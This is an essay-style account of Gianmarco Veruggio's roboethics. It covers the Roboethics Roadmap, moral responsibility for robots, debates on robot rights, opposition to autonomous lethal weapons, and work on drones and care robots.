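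The survey of robots only begins on page 26. The earlier chapters explain moral theories, compare the forms that rules can take, from a personal oath to a law, and collect existing principles. Operto's view that roboethics grew out of earlier fields may explain this order. The thirteen principles "to be followed in Roboethics" include human dignity, informed consent and the sharing of benefits. Most match article headings in UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics almost word for word.

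The survey then covers eight fields: humanoids, industrial production, household robots, networked robots, outdoor robots, health care, the military, and education and entertainment. Marine robotics, Veruggio's speciality, is one subheading under outdoor robots. For each field, the contributors list benefits, problems and recommendations.

The chapter on humanoids illustrates the method. A robot that learns from experience may do things its designers could not predict, so the contributors recommend that operators be able to restrict its autonomy whenever they can't guarantee correct behaviour. They also want a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a serial number like a car's, and encryption for personal data. If a robot helper injured someone at home, investigators could use the serial number to identify the machine and the recorder to reconstruct what it had done. They would still have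 to decide whether the designer, the manufacturer or the user was responsible.

Veruggio limited the Roadmap to problems that he and the other contributors could foresee within about ten years, or until roughly 2016. They judged it premature to examine consciousness, free will or emotions in robots, or whether people would owe robots respect or rights. They also set aside machine ethics, the project of building moral rules into machines. Military robots, terrorism and implants seemed more urgent to them.

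Veruggio also wrote that the Atelier had no authority to issue a declaration of principles. Yet the humanoid chapter recommends that roboticists adopt the spirit of the World Robot Declaration, which participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed in February 2004. Its three points are hopeful predictions that place no duty on anyone who builds a robot: the next generation of robots will live alongside people as partners, assist them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

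In 2005 Veruggio had hoped for a "Rosetta Stone" that would translate ethical guidelines between cultures and religions, but the Roadmap does not provide one. Its chapter on intercultural dialogue is mostly a directory of organisations, including the Pugwash Conference, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the World Transhumanist Association. Elsewhere the Roadmap contrasts European stories of rebellious machines with a Japanese mythology in which machines are always friendly, but leaves the analysis of such differences to later work.

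## What does Veruggio mean by roboethics, and what has he done with the idea?

In *Roboetica*, the slides of a talk about drones, Veruggio (2015) defines roboethics as an applied ethics that develops "scientific/cultural/technical tools" that people of different social groups and beliefs can share. These tools should encourage robotics that benefits society and individuals, and help prevent the misuse of robotics against humankind. He had used almost the same words around 2007 in an article for The Engineer.

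Veruggio's definition commits roboethics in advance to encouraging the development of robots, whereas few people would define medical ethics as a way to encourage medicine. This commitment might make it hard to conclude that some robots should not exist, though Veruggio does conclude this about certain weapons. The definition also fits his wish that roboticists should shape their field before a frightened public does it for them.

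He did not rush to write rules. When South Korea's government was reported to be drawing up an ethical charter for robots, he called it an important step but expected slow progress. He wrote that a charter should contain answers, while people working on roboethics were still identifying the questions. In the meantime, roboticists could borrow the codes of professional organisations and the precautionary principle, which means guarding against a serious danger even before being certain of it.

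### Three levels of ethics

In his slides, Veruggio distinguishes three levels. Roboethics is the ethics of the people involved. If a robot is to bring medicine to people in a care home, for example, they have to decide whether residents should depend on a machine for their medicine, what it may record about them and who answers for a wrong pill. "Robot ethics", which he also calls machine ethics, is the code of conduct that designers build into the robot. If a resident refuses a pill, the robot might offer it once more and then call a nurse. "Robot's ethics" would be the morality of a hypothetical robot that had a conscience, fully understood the consequences of its actions and was free to choose among them. Only a robot like that could be a moral agent, with responsibilities or rights of its own.

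Veruggio accepts machine ethics but holds that roboethics must come first. In a joint interview with Operto from about 2009, he said that "artificial ethics" in control systems would lack its premises unless roboethics first took root in society. People have to decide what is acceptable before a programmer can enforce it in a machine.

Veruggio's labels are easy to confuse, and he has not used them consistently. In Veruggio and Operto, "Robot-Ethics" is the study of technical safety procedures, not of moral codes, but many scholars use "robot ethics" for the whole subject. In *The Quest for Roboethics*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro draws the main distinction more simply, between thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically. He adds that the debate over "moral machines" sometimes blurs the two.

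Peter Asaro, another philosopher, argued against keeping them apart in his 2006 paper *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, which appeared in the same journal issue as one by Veruggio and Operto. According to the abstract in *The Quest for Roboethics*, "ethics in robotics" can mean the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro argued that the best approach covers all three, because robots are part of "socio-technical systems". In the care home, someone might get the wrong pill because a label was badly printed, a program misread it and a nurse had stopped checking. Studying only the staff or only the software would not show how the mistake happened.

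Veruggio can reply that his human ethics already covers the designers who write the software and the nurses who rely on it. That answers the charge that he leaves the machine out. The deeper disagreement is that Asaro imagines a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might gradually move, while Veruggio's scheme has only tools and conscious, free beings.

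### Why people answer for robots

Veruggio wrote in The Engineer that ethics requires a person with free will and the freedom to act, and that robots have neither. In the 2015 slides, he concludes that robots' creators bear the moral responsibility for what robots do, good or bad, because robots are tools that are unaware of the choices their creators made.

The last step needs more support, because a robot's lack of responsibility for an accident doesn't make its designer responsible. We normally blame people only for what they could have foreseen or controlled. In a 2006 paper whose abstract also appears in *The Quest for Roboethics*, Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini examined robots that learn from experience and found limits on how well anyone can predict or explain their behaviour. Veruggio knows of this difficulty, since his slides list a "responsibility gap" among the problems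 of military robots. Asaro's suggestion to turn to legal theory rather than moral theory helps here, because the law can make an owner pay for damage without showing that the owner did anything morally wrong.

John Sullins, a third philosopher in the 2006 issue, set a less demanding standard for moral agency. He argued that a robot need not be a person to qualify, as long as it meets three conditions. It must act with significant independence from its programmers and operators, its behaviour must make sense only if we ascribe to it some intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that shows it understands its responsibility to others. A robot that met all three would have moral rights and responsibilities.

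If "only" is read strictly, hardly any robot would qualify. People find it natural to say that a chess program wants to win, but an engineer can explain its moves without mentioning wants. A defender of Sullins could answer that a neuroscientist might one day explain human behaviour without mentioning intentions either, and we would still hold people responsible. Veruggio therefore has to say what people have that such a robot would lack. He names consciousness and free will, but gives no test for either.

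Even so, his conclusion is widely shared. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, which came out of a 2023 seminar in Germany, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) write that responsible robotics concerns the responsibility of humans rather than machines. They allow that a robot can be causally responsible, in the way that a falling branch is responsible for a dent in a car. They also distinguish several responsibility gaps, including gaps in blame and in public accountability, which suggests that finding the right person to hold responsible is still an open problem.

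### The Pinocchio principle and the star

Veruggio rejects what he calls the "Pinocchio principle", the belief that copying human functions ever more perfectly amounts to making a human being. The name comes from Carlo Collodi's story, in which a wooden puppet becomes a real boy. Veruggio says in the interview that even a robot with symbolic abilities like ours would belong to a different species. In his view, human nature also comes from the relationships in which people grow up after birth, and an intelligence cannot be separated from the body in which it develops. When a robot displays an emotion, it is using emotional language to deal with people, and only the people feel anything.

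In *Robotics. A new science* (2008), Operto made the same point using the example of a service robot that senses its surroundings by ultrasound and infrared. She wrote that the robot has a view of the world that no human will ever have, but that it will never dream of turning into a boy.

These arguments show fairly convincingly that a robot would not be human, but they don't show that it could not be conscious or deserve moral consideration. An octopus has a very different body and upbringing from ours, yet many people believe it can suffer. Veruggio relies here on the theologian José María Galván, whom he quotes as saying that free will transcends time and space, and that a machine therefore cannot imitate it. A reader who thinks human choices take place in the brain will not accept that premise. Veruggio is more careful in one passage, where he says a robot cannot feel emotion, "at least,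 not in the way we do it".

He traces much of the confusion to the use of the same words for people and machines, and proposes a notation to prevent it. He keeps "intelligence" for humans and writes "intelligence*", pronounced "intelligence star", for robots. He fears that without the star, people will reason like someone who knows that dogs have four legs, sees something with four legs and concludes that it is a dog.

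Someone might argue that this robot deserves respect because it has intelligence and every being with intelligence deserves respect. If we add the star, the second premise becomes "this robot has intelligence*". The conclusion then follows only if intelligence* is a kind of intelligence or is enough by itself to deserve respect. The star is useful because it exposes this missing premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

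His mathematical analogy also weakens his argument. He compares the star to the hat in "*x* hat", which mathematicians write for an estimate of the true value *x*. A good estimate comes close to the true value, and with enough data the two may become almost equal. By that analogy, intelligence* would approximate intelligence, which is roughly what believers in the Pinocchio principle think. The star does not appear in his 2015 slides.

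### Whose rights come first

Veruggio says that before discussing robots' rights, "we have to ensure human rights to all the human beings on earth". He observes that in some cultures women and children have fewer rights than adult men, while elsewhere people debate the rights of robots. Operto called the robot-rights debate "frankly ridiculous" while the use of robots in war went largely undiscussed.

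Their complaint gained some force in 2017, when Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and news outlets contrasted this with the limited rights of Saudi women.

The argument is reasonable as a way to set priorities, since a working group with one week in Genoa and a ten-year horizon had good reason to spend its time on weapons and implants. But it is too broad as a general rule, because it would also delay laws against cruelty to animals until every human being was secure. Asaro's question about how people treat robots also does not depend on robots having rights. If a child learns to kick a robot dog, parents may worry about the child. Veruggio has a similar concern, and asks whether children who grow up with robots will be able to tell them from living creatures and whether they will become addicted to them.

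### Robots that learn

Romeo, Veruggio's underwater robot, held whatever depth or heading its pilot chose. A robot that learns is harder to supervise because it has to form its own picture of a place, tell people from objects and improve by trial and error, so nobody can foresee everything it will do. In the interview, Veruggio repeats the call in the *Roboethics Roadmap* to limit the autonomy of such robots and to provide ways to identify them and trace their decisions, partly because criminals could take control of one and change its behaviour.

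The limits allow more autonomy than they first seem to. The interview includes recommendations from ETHICBOTS, a European project on the ethics of robots and related technology that ran from 2005 to 2008. They place humans as high in the chain of control as an analysis of costs, benefits and risks allows. They also reject a rule that a person must approve every action. A car's emergency brake, for example, would be useless if it waited for the driver's consent. But a manufacturer could argue that the costs and benefits favour more autonomy in almost any product, so the recommendation gives little guidance until somebody decides how to count them.

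Supporters of machine ethics argue instead that a robot needs some moral competence of its own, because its designers cannot foresee every situation. In the Italian version of his 2005 paper, Veruggio quotes J. Storrs Hall's stronger view that it is arrogant to assume humans are the summit of goodness, and that our machines will be better than us. If Hall is right, leaving every moral judgement to humans could make things worse.

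Veruggio would reply that "better" needs a standard, and that people have to set it. This is a good reason for people to choose the rules but a weaker one for them to make each decision, since a machine might follow those rules more closely than people do.

### No "license to kill"

That possibility matters most in war. In the interview, Veruggio gives technical reasons against letting robots decide to kill. Robots could not distinguish friends or bystanders from enemies as well as people could, every program contains bugs, and an enemy might take over a robot and turn it against its owners. He also concedes that waiting for a human decision can make a robot respond too late.

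Veruggio argues that, whatever the state of the technology, only humans may decide the fate of other humans in civilised societies, because only beings with reason and free will can bear moral responsibility. He considered a robot's "license to kill" too grave for any nation to grant alone and wanted a thorough international debate. He also proposed adding an "R" chapter, for robots, to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He predicted that people would campaign to "ban the killer robots", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013.

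By 2015 he had become firmer. In his slides, he put the question of "IF" a fully autonomous robot may kill a human before "when, how, and where", and on the next slide he answered "NO".

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who attended the Sanremo symposium, made the best-known case on the other side in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, because they don't feel the fear, anger or desire for revenge that lead soldiers to commit crimes, and they need not shoot first to protect themselves. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against those laws and blocks any that would break them. He did not think robots were ready, and later supported a moratorium until they were.

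Veruggio's technical objections also apply to the governor. If the robot mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle, the governor may approve the attack because it relies on the same faulty identification. But better sensors and software would weaken this objection, and Arkin's claim only requires robots to make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do. The moral disagreement would remain. Arkin can say that humans do decide, when they write the rules and send the robot out. Veruggio's principle excludes this only if it requires a human to decide about each particular person to be killed.

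The international debate he wanted has taken place, with limited results. On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but the countries did not commit to making the rules binding. A proposal by seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, to open negotiations on a rulebook failed. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording, and Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content just to talk about the issue for a 14th year.

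The decision falls well short of an "R" chapter. It also shows a weakness in Veruggio's demand. He wanted no nation to grant the licence alone, but the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a ban. While the talks go on, states that want such weapons can develop them, and activists told ABC News that armed drones that can strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts. Veruggio had warned in the interview that abstention "ends up favoring the strongest", and although he was thinking of multinational corporations, the remark applies at least as well to military powers.

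### From the handbook to social robots

The first edition of the *Springer Handbook of Robotics* (2008), a standard reference work for engineers, included a chapter on roboethics by Veruggio and Operto. The American roboticist George Bekey joined them for the 2016 edition. Veruggio also wrote the article *Roboethics: Ethics Applied to Robotics* (2011) with Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos, and a book chapter published in 2012 with the philosopher Keith Abney.

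His 2015 paper on drones, also with Operto, has the same title as the talk and presumably makes many of the same points. The talk divides drones by use into civil, security, military and "unconventional", which includes espionage, crime and terrorism. For civil drones, Veruggio worried about reliability, privacy, hacking and a lack of legislation. By the last he probably meant that the existing rules were incomplete, since he also listed penalties under Italian law, including a fine of at least €56,664 for flying without insurance.

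The military drones in the talk flew by themselves but officially fired only on human command, so they did not yet have the "license to kill" that Veruggio opposed. But some of their operators sat near Las Vegas, thousands of kilometres from the people they attacked, and saw the results only through a camera. He feared that for some of them killing would come to resemble a video game. He also pointed out that the United States used drones in countries it was not officially at war with, and that terrorists could do the same anywhere.

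He then turned to robots that care for older people. CNR's publication list includes two studies from 2018 with Melissa Ferretti and Giovanna Morgavi, one on whether older people would accept such a robot and one on what it should be like. A 2019 study with two more colleagues took "a semantic approach" to the human-like features of a robot caregiver. Judging by the title, the researchers probably analysed the words people used to describe the robot they wanted. The list gives no sample sizes or results.

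In his 2022 lecture *Twenty Years of Roboethics*, Veruggio argues that social robots raise harder questions than industrial ones because they work with people instead of replacing them. He draws "positive conclusions" about their usefulness from recent trials, but admits that the trials lacked the continuity needed to produce acceptable models, so they are weak support for his optimism. His practical advice is sounder. He recommends long-term investment and training for families and teachers as well as professional carers.

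The lecture also moves a little towards machine ethics. Veruggio wants robots to be able to make ethical, legal and social distinctions themselves, "if possible". This fits his three levels, provided that people choose the distinctions. But he gives the idea more weight than he did in 2006, when the *Roboethics Roadmap* set machine ethics aside. He also asks how ready we are to accept "alien intelligences". He uses "intelligences" without a star, though "alien" serves a similar purpose.

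### Honours and recent activity

According to Pransky, the Liguria Region gave Veruggio its award for innovation in 2006. In 2009 he became a Commander of the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic for his work on science and society. The order is Italy's most senior, and Commander is the third of its five ranks, though Pransky calls the award one of the country's highest civilian honours.

By 2015 he was honorary president of Scuola di Robotica. In 2017 he headed the Genoa unit of his institute at the CNR, but the biography for his 2022 lecture describes him as a Senior Research Associate there, so he may have retired from the staff by then.

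No public statement of his from 2025 has come to light, but he was still taking part in the debate in 2026. The cover of the February issue of the Italian monthly *Formiche* names him among seven contributors to *Benvenuti nell'era degli umanoidi* (Siciliano, Hope and colleagues, 2026), a feature on humanoid robots. The roboticist Bruno Siciliano, who co-edited the Springer handbook, opens the feature by arguing that Europe, and especially Italy, can compete with the United States and China by building robots that adapt to people and respect their dignity and privacy.
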